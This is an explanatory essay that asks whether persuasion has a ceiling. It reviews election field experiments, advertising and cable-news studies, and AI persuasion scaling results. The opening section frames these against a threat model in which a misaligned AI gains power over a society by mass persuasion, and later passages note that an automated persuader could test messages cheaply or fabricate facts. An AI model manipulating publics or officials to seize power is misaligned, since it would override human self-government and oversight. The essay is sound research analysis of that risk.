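# Does persuasion have a ceiling? Campaign experiments, AI scaling curves and takeover by mass persuasion

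## What a ceiling on persuasion would mean

Persuasion means changing people's opinions or actions by argument, information or appeal, rather than by force or payment. Political scientists have measured it for decades, mostly around elections. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can persuade people. This research helps address an AI safety question, which is whether an AI system could gain decisive power over a society by persuading the public or whether persuasion would reach a limit first.

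The system is usually misaligned, meaning an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the scenario, it needs no weapons or robots of its own. Soldiers, officials and engineers do the work because it has persuaded enough of them, or enough of the voters and leaders they answer to. This is mass persuasion, which means changing the views or actions of a large public. Recruiting a few well-placed people is a different task, and evidence about voters is only loosely relevant to it.

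### Early statements of the threat

An early written version is Kokotajlo's (2020) *Persuasion Tools*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute. The tools he had in mind were software that analyses audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and programs that coach a human persuader through a conversation. He argued that these might become powerful before AI matches people in general ability, partly because a program, unlike a human propagandist, can learn from millions of conversations. He expected slow progress and improving defences. He mainly feared that societies would get worse at noticing and solving their problems, a milder outcome than the AI takeover mentioned in the essay's subtitle.

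Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of this idea on 25 October 2023. In a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", but he offered no measure of either. He was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than intentional takeover, according to the summary of a later podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

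AI may become good at persuasion early, because conversations are short, give immediate feedback and can be collected in bulk. This makes persuasion much easier to train with machine learning than planning over several years. On the other hand, people who changed important decisions after a brief talk with an untrusted stranger would have fared badly during human evolution, so people probably evolved to resist this kind of persuasion. But that argument doesn't apply to friends, partners and advisers, whose influence builds up over months. AI companions could gain influence in the same way, and they aren't limited, as people are, by the time that close relationships take.

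Part of Altman's prediction now has experimental support. In *Import AI 462*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised four experiments in which AI systems changed people's views more in text conversations than debaters and professional canvassers did. He concluded that those who control AI could change society, a worry as much about the systems' owners as about the systems themselves. The experiments don't settle whether persuasion has a limit, because beating the old record shows only that any limit is higher than that record.

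Two findings are usually cited in reply to concerns about mass persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) drew on 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's persuasiveness rises only with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase adds the same few points.

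### How an experiment measures persuasion

Both findings rest on random assignment. Researchers decide by chance who gets the persuasive message and who gets something irrelevant or nothing, then ask everyone the same question. Apart from the luck of the draw, the groups should differ on average only in the message, so the gap between their average answers is an estimate of the treatment effect. Comparing people who chose to watch a candidate's video with people who did not would be much less informative, because many of the viewers already liked the candidate.

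*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 5,267 paid survey-takers from Prolific. Some watched an unrelated placebo video, some watched a real campaign advertisement, and others exchanged messages with a chatbot instructed to argue one side. Everyone then rated a policy on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For a policy of charging illegal immigrants the lower, in-state college fees, the chatbot's treatment effect was 0.476 of a step, with a standard error of 0.046.

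The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimate due to chance in the draw. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.39 to 0.57. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

When an interval includes zero, the message may have had no effect, but the interval doesn't prove that. If a trial gives an interval from minus 2 to plus 2, an effect of 1 remains possible and an effect of 10 looks very unlikely. A null result is therefore stronger evidence against persuasion when the interval is narrower.

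### Scale points are not votes

Many persuasion studies ask people to rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues did so and, like many researchers, called movement on the scale "percentage points". A 10-point effect means that the average answer moved by 10, but "percentage points" can be misread as meaning that 10 people in every 100 changed sides, so "scale points" is the safer name.

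The number of people who change sides depends on where they started. In the invented example below, each of 100 voters will vote yes on a proposal if their agreement with it is above 50, and no otherwise.

| Where the 100 voters start | What the message does | Average shift | New yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 20, 50 at 80 | moves everyone up 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 at 20, 40 at 45, 30 at 80 | moves everyone up 10 | 10 | 40 |
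| 10 at 0, 90 at 80 | moves the 10 from 0 to 100, the rest not at all | 10 | 10 |

A divided electorate can absorb a 10-point shift without one changed vote, and an undecided one can swing by 40.

In the trial by Chen and colleagues, too, similar shifts in average opinion moved different shares of people to the chatbot's side. The average answer moved by 0.434 of a step on the minimum wage, where the chatbot argued against a rise to $15 an hour, and by 0.476 on college fees. The scale has four steps from end to end, so these shifts are about 11 and 12 points out of 100, too close for the trial to distinguish. But the share of people who took the chatbot's side rose by 12.5 percentage points on the minimum wage and 20.3 on college fees. The starting points probably account for much of the gap. Before the trial, the average participant was a full step from the neutral midpoint on the minimum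 wage, on the side opposite the chatbot's, and less than half a step from it on college fees.

Even that refers to support for a policy, and a person can change their mind about college fees and still vote for the same candidate. Field researchers mostly count votes. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) described how the organisation Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have. The average-sized model in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar-looking effect of 5.77, but that is in points of agreement, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

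The same unit can also measure different things within a single study. In the experiments that Clark summarised, the advantage of 5.9 percentage points over professional canvassers is a gap in agreement with a policy, while the figure of 10.8 percentage points is a share of a £1 bonus that participants could give to charity, or about 11 pence.

### Three claims behind one word

People who say that persuasion has a ceiling may mean any of three things.

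One kind of ceiling is an asymptote, a level of effect that a single exposure can approach but never pass, whatever the skill, effort or computing power used. If the asymptote for a short written message were 12 points, even a perfect writer could get no more than 12 points.

Another is diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before but always adds something. A logarithmic curve has this shape and rises without limit.

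The remaining claim is that even a message that strongly persuades the people who read it may change public opinion only slightly overall, because most people never see it, forget it, or hear the opposite from someone else.

An asymptote and plain diminishing returns are hard to tell apart in data. Suppose that one family of models gains 3 points with every tenfold increase in size, for ever, while another follows a curve that levels off at 12 points. (For the second, take 12/(1 + e^(1−k)), where k is the number of tenfold increases.)

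| Model size, relative to the smallest | Logarithmic curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 18.0 | 11.8 |

In the first three rows, the curves differ by at most about a fifth of a point. The standard error of the college-fees estimate, converted to a 100-point scale, was a little over one point, so an equally precise experiment at those three sizes could not tell the curves apart. By the last row, one curve is about six points above the other and still rising.

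The invented numbers are close to real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or 2.9 points per tenfold increase. They also wrote of an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points. But they fitted a straight line, which has no ceiling, and adding terms that let it bend did not improve the prediction. They based their case for a ceiling on a separate observation about why larger models did better, and added that models trained specifically to persuade might go higher.

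Diminishing returns can still stop someone in practice. On the logarithmic curve above, getting from 9 points to 30 takes seven more tenfold increases in model size, or a model ten million times larger, which nobody could build. A persuader who can only increase model size therefore effectively faces a ceiling. That limit is specific to size, and other methods, such as special training or a longer conversation, each have their own curve.

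Survey researchers also use the word in the term "ceiling effect", which occurs when people's answers are already so near the top of the scale that they have no room to rise. This is a flaw in the measurement scale, and to avoid it, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues on which average opinion was moderate.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

For the limit across a population, the standard starting point is a model by the political scientist John Zaller, from his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message, which means meeting it and taking it in, and must then accept it. The chance that a message changes someone is the product of the two:

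chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting, once received

Zaller saw that the same trait can make people more likely to receive a message and less likely to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive almost every message but reject most of those that clash with their views. People who ignore politics would be easier to convince, but few messages reach them. With invented numbers, a close follower might have a 90% chance of receiving a message and a 5% chance of accepting it once received, which makes a 4.5% chance of changing their mind. For someone who ignores politics, the chances might be 10% and 50%, which gives 5%. Someone in between, with 50% and 20%, is the most likely to change, at 10%.

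The product also limits how many people a message can persuade. If 3 people in 100 receive the message, it can persuade at most 3 in 100, even if everyone who hears it accepts it. A persuader who argues better raises only the acceptance term, unless they are also good at getting an audience.

Survey experiments almost entirely remove the first step because they pay participants to attend to the message. Chen and colleagues told 12 academics and campaign practitioners about a video that had a 16-point effect in a survey, and asked how much of that effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad they could not skip. The median answer was 14%, or a little over 2 points. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, and all of them were guesses. Still, the exercise shows how a message can have a large effect in a survey and a very small one in a campaign without either result being wrong.

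The model describes one message, and a limit on the effect of one message does not determine the limit for many. Suppose no single exposure can add more than 10 points, and half of any accumulated effect fades before the next exposure. The effect just after each exposure is then at most 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. If nothing faded, the total could climb to the end of the scale, and if everything faded between exposures, it would never pass 10. This generously assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first. Still, the rate of fading and the number of times people come back matter as much to the total as the strength of any one message.

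In a general election, voters hear from both sides, and each side's messages partly offset the other's. A field experiment in that setting estimates the effect of one more contact on people who have already heard a good deal from both campaigns. That effect may be close to zero even where a one-sided campaign would persuade many people.

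## Field experiments on election campaigns

The idea that campaigns change few votes is older than the experiments that now support it. In a 1940 panel study, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month through the presidential race. Most people had a candidate early on, few switched, and the campaign mainly strengthened existing preferences. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) similarly argued that the mass media usually reinforce opinions and seldom convert anyone. Political scientists call this view "minimal effects".

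A panel study has no control group, though, so critics could reasonably reply that two campaigns of similar strength might each persuade many voters and cancel each other out in the totals. By the 2010s, most reviews of the field treated the minimal-effects view as refuted, largely because of observational studies.

Randomising individual voters avoids the cancelling problem, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in which group can't aim a reply at only one group. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* relies mainly on this design, and its estimate of zero revived the old view in a stronger form. If the estimate is right, campaign contact late in a general election persuades almost nobody, so there is little to cancel out.

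### Forty experiments and nine more

Kalla and Broockman collected every public study they could find that credibly estimated how American campaigns' mail, phone calls, visits or advertising affected people's choice of candidate. They found 40, most of them randomised trials. They also asked other researchers for unpublished work, because trials that find no effect often go unpublished, and learned of at least five more null results that nobody had written up. They expressed each result in percentage points of the vote and combined the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

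For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 of a percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. Survey answers don't explain why the effect was so small, since trials that randomised whole precincts and used no survey answers gave −0.02. The individual results varied about as much as they would by chance alone, so there is no sign that some campaigns worked very well while others backfired. But many of the trials were too small to reveal such a mixture, including one canvassing trial with an interval from −64 to 112.

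In-person visits raise turnout more than mail or calls do, so they should also persuade best, but there was the least evidence about their persuasive effect. Eight earlier studies of personal contact near an election found an average effect on persuasion of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. To get a better estimate, Kalla and Broockman advised Working America, a group affiliated with the American union federation AFL-CIO, on nine studies of its doorstep canvassing in 2015 and 2016. Seven were randomised trials. The other two compared how opinion changed over time among voters whom canvassers did and didn't reach, which is weaker evidence because opinion in the two groups might have changed differently without any canvassing.

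In the trials, Working America mailed voters an invitation to an online survey with dozens of questions on politics and culture, so that nothing obviously tied the survey to a later visit. Canvassers then called on the people who had enrolled. They used the same opening with everyone until they had confirmed that the right person was at the door, then gave one group the campaign message and the other a placebo message. In the campaign message, canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter, presented Working America as independent of any party, and explained the candidates' records on that issue. Afterwards, the organisation sent follow-up surveys to everyone in either group who had answered the door.

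The placebo visit matters because most people don't come to the door. If canvassers reach one voter in four, a 4-point effect on those they reach shrinks to 1 point across everyone on the list, which a survey can easily miss. Comparing people who heard the message with people who heard the placebo avoids this dilution. The outcome was an index of survey answers about vote choice and opinions of the candidates, not a count of ballots, and Kalla and Broockman converted it to approximate percentage points.

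Across the randomised trials with surveys in the last two months of 2016, the average effect was about −0.25 percentage points, with a standard error of one point. A conversation might therefore have won over one voter in 100, but very probably not five. Adding the two non-randomised studies and the older trials of personal contact raised the estimate to 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

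Organisational weakness does not explain why Working America moved almost nobody from one party's candidate to the other's. Its canvass in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly two points, 43% more than the average for such efforts. The same people, using scripts by the same writers, did this work and the canvassing that failed to move voters between parties.

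### Where campaigns did persuade

Contact long before election day sometimes worked. Kalla and Broockman found four campaigns in which researchers had measured an early effect and later checked whether it lasted. In three of these, they could also see the effect of the same contact when the campaign repeated it close to the election. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, survey soon after | Early contact, later survey | Same contact near election day |
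|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

In every row, the early gain had mostly or entirely disappeared by the later survey. The television effect faded within a week. The figures in the last column are less certain, because each has a standard error of about two points. The mailers' fall from 3.0 to 1.6 could easily be chance, but the gap between the early and late canvasses in Ohio is too large to be chance. Early contact did not always work. Working America's first Ohio canvass, in late May and June, did nothing measurable for its Senate candidate, and the August canvass that helped in the Senate race had no effect on the presidential race.

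The other exception arises when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the opposing side spends heavily to find the voters who would object to it. In Oregon in 2008, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group surveyed voters and then mailed only those who shared its view, many of whom wrongly thought that the Republican senator did too. The mailer corrected this mistake and shifted the vote by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets about the governor's support for a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Support for the governor's opponent rose among Black voters and fell among white voters, which the organisation had not foreseen. It then removed many white voters from its lists.

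Targeting of this kind also produced Working America's gain of 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates* gives a figure of 9.3 for a Senate race in another state.

Those numbers come without intervals, and the journal article reports weaker results for the retargeted canvasses in Ohio and North Carolina. Across four races in those states, the average effect was just under one percentage point, with a standard error of about one. Only the effect in the Ohio presidential race was distinguishable from zero on its own, at 2.75 points (interval 0.3 to 5.2). The largest of several noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect, and Kalla and Broockman warned that all of the late exceptions might be flukes. If the gains are real, they came from repeated trial and error, which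 is expensive for a canvassing organisation and would be much cheaper for an automated persuader.

For ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and no party label appears beside the choices, the average effect was 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but less certain. Its interval includes zero (−1.4 to 10.4), so the claim that campaigns persuade in primaries depends on a few individual trials, such as Philadelphia's.

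### Advertising effects that are small but above zero

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television, which takes the largest share of campaign money. Together, several later studies of advertising suggest that its average effect is above zero but very small.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned members of a national survey panel to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The average campaign advertisement shifted opinion of the candidate it concerned by 0.049 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. It shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which the experiments couldn't distinguish from zero. A later *Errata* corrects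 eight numbers in the paper, including the largest weekly effect on opinion, which was 0.43 rather than above 0.5, but doesn't change the paper's conclusions.

Campaign professionals often say that persuasion depends on the right message reaching the right person at the right moment. If so, a small average effect could hide some large ones. Coppock and colleagues looked for these by comparing attacks with promotion, candidates' advertisements with those of outside groups, Democrats with Republicans and independents, and contested states with safe ones. The differences were all small. The same advertisement also worked about as well in one month as in another, which seems to conflict with the finding that contact stops working near election day. Part of the explanation may be that a survey company had asked these viewers to watch and questioned them straight afterwards.

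Campaigns' own tests gave similar results. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained the testing company Swayable's full archive of 146 experiments, which covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, no one could have withheld disappointing results. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in non-presidential races in 2018, 1.2 points in non-presidential races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Swayable's clients were Democratic or left-leaning. The company measured effects immediately, and the researchers expected much smaller effects in the field.

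They also estimated how much the effects of advertisements vary, apart from chance. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 1.5 points in 2018 and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two groups of 2020 races. A rough estimate, assuming that true effects follow a bell curve, is that the best of 20 presidential advertisements would have an effect of about 1.4 points, compared with an average of 0.8, and the best of 1,000 would have an effect of about 1.8. For the 2018 races, the best of 1,000 would have an effect of about 7 points. Choosing the best advertisements of the kinds campaigns already make would therefore help a great deal in an obscure race but rather little in a presidential one. These estimates do not cover wholly different kinds of message.

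Hewitt and colleagues also found no features that reliably predicted which advertisements would persuade. They coded the advertisements for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that theorists or consultants recommend, but the features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. In their simulations, a campaign did best by spending more than a tenth of its media budget on testing. A persuader would apparently have to learn again in each election what works, which favours whoever can run the most tests.

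*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) used election results instead of surveys. It covered more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer, and measured which party had run more advertisements in each county during the last 64 days. A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because campaigns may advertise where they already expect to do well. The study therefore tracked how results changed over time as the balance of advertising changed. It also compared counties on either side of a border between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising.

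Sides and colleagues found that advertising moved votes at every level of office. Each airing had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, Senate and House as in a presidential race, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for lesser state offices. HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* reported an earlier estimate from the same researchers that running 1,000 more advertisements than the opponent gains a candidate about 0.2 of a percentage point. They found little sign that advertisements worked by getting one party's supporters to turn out, so most of the effect seems to have come from persuasion.

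An effect of this size can be enough to tip a close state. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by about 0.7 percentage points. But the takeover scenario mostly requires winning over a whole public, which is much harder than tipping a close contest.

Online advertising has done no better. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements across precincts, showing them more than 1.1 million times, and found a small and fairly precisely estimated effect on the Democratic share of the vote. In the largest recent test, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Removal had no detectable effect on opinions of the candidates, political knowledge,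 polarisation, turnout or belief in the election's legitimacy. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters, and many simply asked for money, so they had less room to change minds.

Because the advertisements were cheap, they could have been good value despite the null result. A Cato Institute research brief on the experiment put the upper limit at 30 net votes per $1,000 of spending, compared with earlier estimates of about 6 votes per $1,000 for television. The experiment therefore couldn't rule out that social media advertising was several times better value than television. At 6 votes per $1,000, and with no diminishing returns, a million votes would cost about $167 million. That price limits a campaign with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show how persuasive a message can be.

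### Why a contact does so little

A more skilled persuader might overcome some obstacles to persuasion but not others, so the reason for the small effects matters as much as their size.

Party loyalty is the usual explanation. American voters increasingly hold views that match their party's, and most vote by the party label on the ballot regardless of what a canvasser says. If this is right, a better argument for the other party's candidate would win few extra votes as long as the labels stayed the same, and a persuader would do better to change the positions that party leaders take. The ballot-measure results fit this explanation, and so does a result from North Carolina. Leaflets that canvassers left at the door in that state also promoted a candidate in an officially nonpartisan race for its Supreme Court, and in that race they moved the index by about 9 points (standard error 4).

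But loyalty can't be the whole story. Voters without a party ought then to be much easier to move, and neither Kalla and Broockman nor Coppock and colleagues found that independents were. (True independents are rare, and most people who call themselves independent lean towards a party.)

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, examine whether these effects are small because voters are loyal to their party or because they already know most of what a campaign could tell them. In four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, they showed 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people. Messages were more persuasive when they were about a candidate voters knew less about, and when they contained more information. Some people abandoned their own party's candidate, which would not happen if loyalty alone determined their choice.

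This pattern resembles Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for combining new evidence with what one already believes. In a simple version, a person who has already absorbed *k* equally informative facts about a candidate moves by a fraction of the distance between their present view and the view that the new fact supports:

share of the distance moved = 1 / (k + 1)

Suppose the distance is 50 points. Someone who knows four facts about a candidate for state treasurer moves 10 points on hearing a fifth, while someone who knows 99 facts about a president moves half a point on hearing another. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern in the advertising studies, where effects are larger for more obscure offices. On this account, a persuader gains little from eloquence alone but can gain by finding relevant facts the voter doesn't know, as in the Oregon mailer. When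 voters already know almost everything relevant to their choice, there may be few such facts left. A persuader willing to make up facts would have more to use, but opponents or journalists might expose the fabrications.

Opposing campaigns can also weaken a message. When people hear both sides, neither side's arguments stand out. Political scientists have seen this in experiments on framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasise. If competition is the main obstacle, a persuader's effect depends on its advantage over its rivals. Two equally skilled persuaders would leave opinion roughly where it was, while one with no capable rival might move it a long way. But competition alone isn't enough to erase an effect, since most of the primaries and ballot measures in the meta-analysis were also hard-fought.

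The remaining possible explanation is inattention, a failure at the first of Zaller's two steps, which only skill at winning attention would overcome. For advertisements in a feed, inattention may be a large part of the explanation. It can't explain Working America's results in 2016, because the canvassers had spoken to voters in person about the issue each voter had just named as most important.

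The canvassing results therefore suggest that persuasion is limited by party loyalty, prior information and competing campaigns, which overlap. All three obstacles are strongest late in a general election between two familiar parties. They would weaken in a race with unknown candidates, on a new issue, or where one side controlled what people hear.

### One more contact and a whole campaign

Nearly all the trials measure only the marginal effect of campaigning, which is the difference that one more contact makes. The total effect is the difference between months of campaigning and none. When these trials find that campaign contact has no effect, they therefore don't show that voters can't be persuaded, or that persuasion has a ceiling that would hold even for a superhuman persuader.

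The two can differ greatly. Suppose repeated contact moves a voting public toward a limit, and every five contacts halve the remaining distance. The table compares a public whose limit is 10 points with one whose limit is 40.

| Contacts so far | Total effect, limit 10 | Gain from one more | Total effect, limit 40 | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 30 | 1.3 |
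| 40 | 10.0 | 0.005 | 39.8 | 0.02 |

A trial that starts after 40 contacts would find no effect in either place, although one public is four times as persuadable as the other. Even the meta-analysis, with an interval about 0.8 points wide, would not be precise enough to detect the difference. If both parties had made 40 contacts, their large effects might also cancel out and leave the polls unchanged throughout. A null result like this shows that the curve is flat at that point, but not how much the earlier contacts persuaded people.

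Kalla and Broockman anticipated part of this objection. They reported that the great majority of voters in their 2016 trials had received no other persuasive visit at home, and they pointed to the effects in competitive primaries. Both findings are evidence against the idea that voters had grown tired of canvassers. They don't rule out a broader saturation by news coverage, conversation and advertising together. Such saturation is close to Kalla and Broockman's own explanation for the zero effect, which is that by election day voters have already absorbed whatever they care to retain.

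They also acknowledged that many effects too small for a field experiment to detect could add up. If each of ten contacts gained the campaign half a point, near the top of their interval, and none of the effects faded, the total gain would be 5 points. They suggested that a party could test this by randomly choosing which districts to contest, or which strategy to use in each, to compare entire campaigns.

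Some of the advertising research comes closer to measuring a total effect. Sides and colleagues measured the effect of the balance of television advertising over two months, and Allcott and colleagues removed political advertising from one platform for six weeks. Both found modest effects in the presidential race, which is evidence against a very large hidden effect of those media in that setting. But everything else continued as usual in both studies, including the rest of the media, the party labels and the other side's campaign.

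Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argued instead that experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because they test a single message apart from everything else voters hear in a real election, often before party loyalties have fully taken effect. This is a fair criticism of tests that show advertisements to paid viewers, but it applies to campaigns as they now exist, which may use only part of what is possible.

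One reason to think so is a method called deep canvassing, in which the canvasser spends longer at the door, asks about the voter's own experiences and listens without arguing. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested this approach in a placebo-controlled trial with 501 voters in South Florida. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still present three months later. The trial measured attitudes to a group of people, not support for a party's candidate, so it doesn't contradict the zero effect found in general elections. It does show that ordinary political conversations have weak, short-lived effects partly because of what the canvasser does. Similarly, turnout researchers used ideas from psychology to make kinds of contact that had seemed weak effective.

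The trials also leave out much of what politicians do. A candidate can change position, draw media coverage or change what the election is about, and a party can alter what its label stands for. None of this varies between a treatment group and a control group who live in the same state and watch the same candidates. Over decades, American opinion on gay rights moved much further than any campaign contact has moved votes. This happened through sustained advocacy and the replacement of older generations by younger ones. The experiments were not designed to measure persuasion on that timescale, or persuasion through the leaders whom voters follow.

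## Studies of broadcast media and propaganda

Researchers can send canvassers to randomly chosen homes, but they can hardly assign four years of television at random to half a country. They therefore study the effects of months or years of one-sided broadcasting through natural experiments, in which an accident determines who receives a message. For example, hills may block a radio signal to one village but not the next, or a cable company may have room for a new channel in one town but not in a neighbouring one. If the accident is unrelated to politics, researchers can compare the votes of people who could and couldn't receive the broadcasts, much as they would compare treatment and control groups.

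Without such an accident, viewers' choices would distort the comparison. Gregory Martin, a political scientist who studies cable news, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the percentage of Republicans among Fox News viewers is roughly double that among CNN viewers. Much of that gap comes from conservatives choosing a conservative channel.

### The persuasion rate

These accidents often change what only a few people watch, so even a very persuasive channel may barely affect a town's vote. Economists therefore calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached who change their behaviour, among those not already behaving as the message asks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give this formula:

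persuasion rate = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here *y* is the share of a group who do what the message asks, *e* is the share who receive the message, and T and C stand for the treatment and control groups. The term *y_0* is the share who would have done it without the message, and is usually approximated by the control group's *y*.

In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, canvassers urged people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% among people assigned a visit and 44.8% among the rest, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people on their list, so the effect on those they reached was 2.4 / 0.279, or 8.6 points. Since 44.8% would have voted anyway, only 55.2% were left to persuade, and the persuasion rate was 8.6 / 0.552, or 15.6%. The visits therefore persuaded about one in six of the people reached who would not otherwise have voted.

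| Message | Outcome | Raw effect (points) | Extra people exposed | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing in New Haven, 1998 | turnout | 2.4 | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Democratic vote share | 11.2 | 94% | 19.5% |
| *Denver Post*'s endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | support for Gore | 3.1 | 100% (assumed) | 6.5% |
| Fox News on local cable, 2000 | Republican vote share | 0.4 | 3.7% | 11.6% |
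| Independent television in Russia, 1999 | opposition vote share | 6.3 | 47% | 7.7% |

(For the subscription, Fox News and Russia, DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjusted the formula because a message can make people switch parties or start voting.)

The newspaper's raw effect was 28 times that of Fox News, mostly because nearly everyone offered the paper counted as exposed, while few people in a town began watching Fox when it arrived. The persuasion rates are much closer.

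DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate depends on the message, on what people already believe and on who is sending it. The rate is also an average over everything people have received, whereas most campaign trials measure a marginal effect. It also depends on how it is calculated. For the newspaper subscription, an earlier calculation that counted non-voters in the total gave 10.9% instead of 19.5%.

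A more basic problem is that people decide whether to listen. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee show that the usual formula for the persuasion rate generally doesn't estimate the share of people whom a message causes to act, and often overstates it. The formula assumes that people who tune in were as likely as anyone else to agree already. If they were less likely to, the formula underestimates the share of listeners who didn't already agree. Because it divides by that share, the rate comes out too high.

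### Fox News and the order of cable channels

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996. Most towns had a single cable company with limited channel space, and the companies reached agreements with Fox at different times. By November 2000, about 20% of towns with cable carried it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared towns with and without the channel, 9,256 in all, by how much the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where it was available, or about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

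Towns that had Fox News in 2000 had not been drifting towards the Republicans before the channel arrived. Its presence in 2000 did not predict changes in their vote between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.7 points in Senate races that it hardly covered, so it seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush. DellaVigna and Kaplan also found signs that it brought out new conservative voters in Democratic districts, so part of the gain came from mobilising people rather than converting them.

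How persuasive Fox appears depends on who counts as a viewer. Its availability raised the share of residents who recalled watching it in the past week by an estimated 12.7 percentage points, and the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. Dividing the gain in votes by the gain in viewers, with a small correction for turnout, gives a persuasion rate of 3.4%. Counting only people whose diaries show at least one full half hour of Fox in a week makes the audience much smaller and raises the rate to 11.6%. Other comparisons gave rates of up to 8% for the broader definition and 28% for the narrower one.

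The main objection is that many towns were misclassified. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu 2017) used more accurate records and found that nearly 40% of the supposed control towns did have Fox on cable in 2000. With corrected data the effect was 0.26 to 0.36 points, still above zero. DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect in an earlier draft. An effect this small is evidently sensitive to how researchers measure it.

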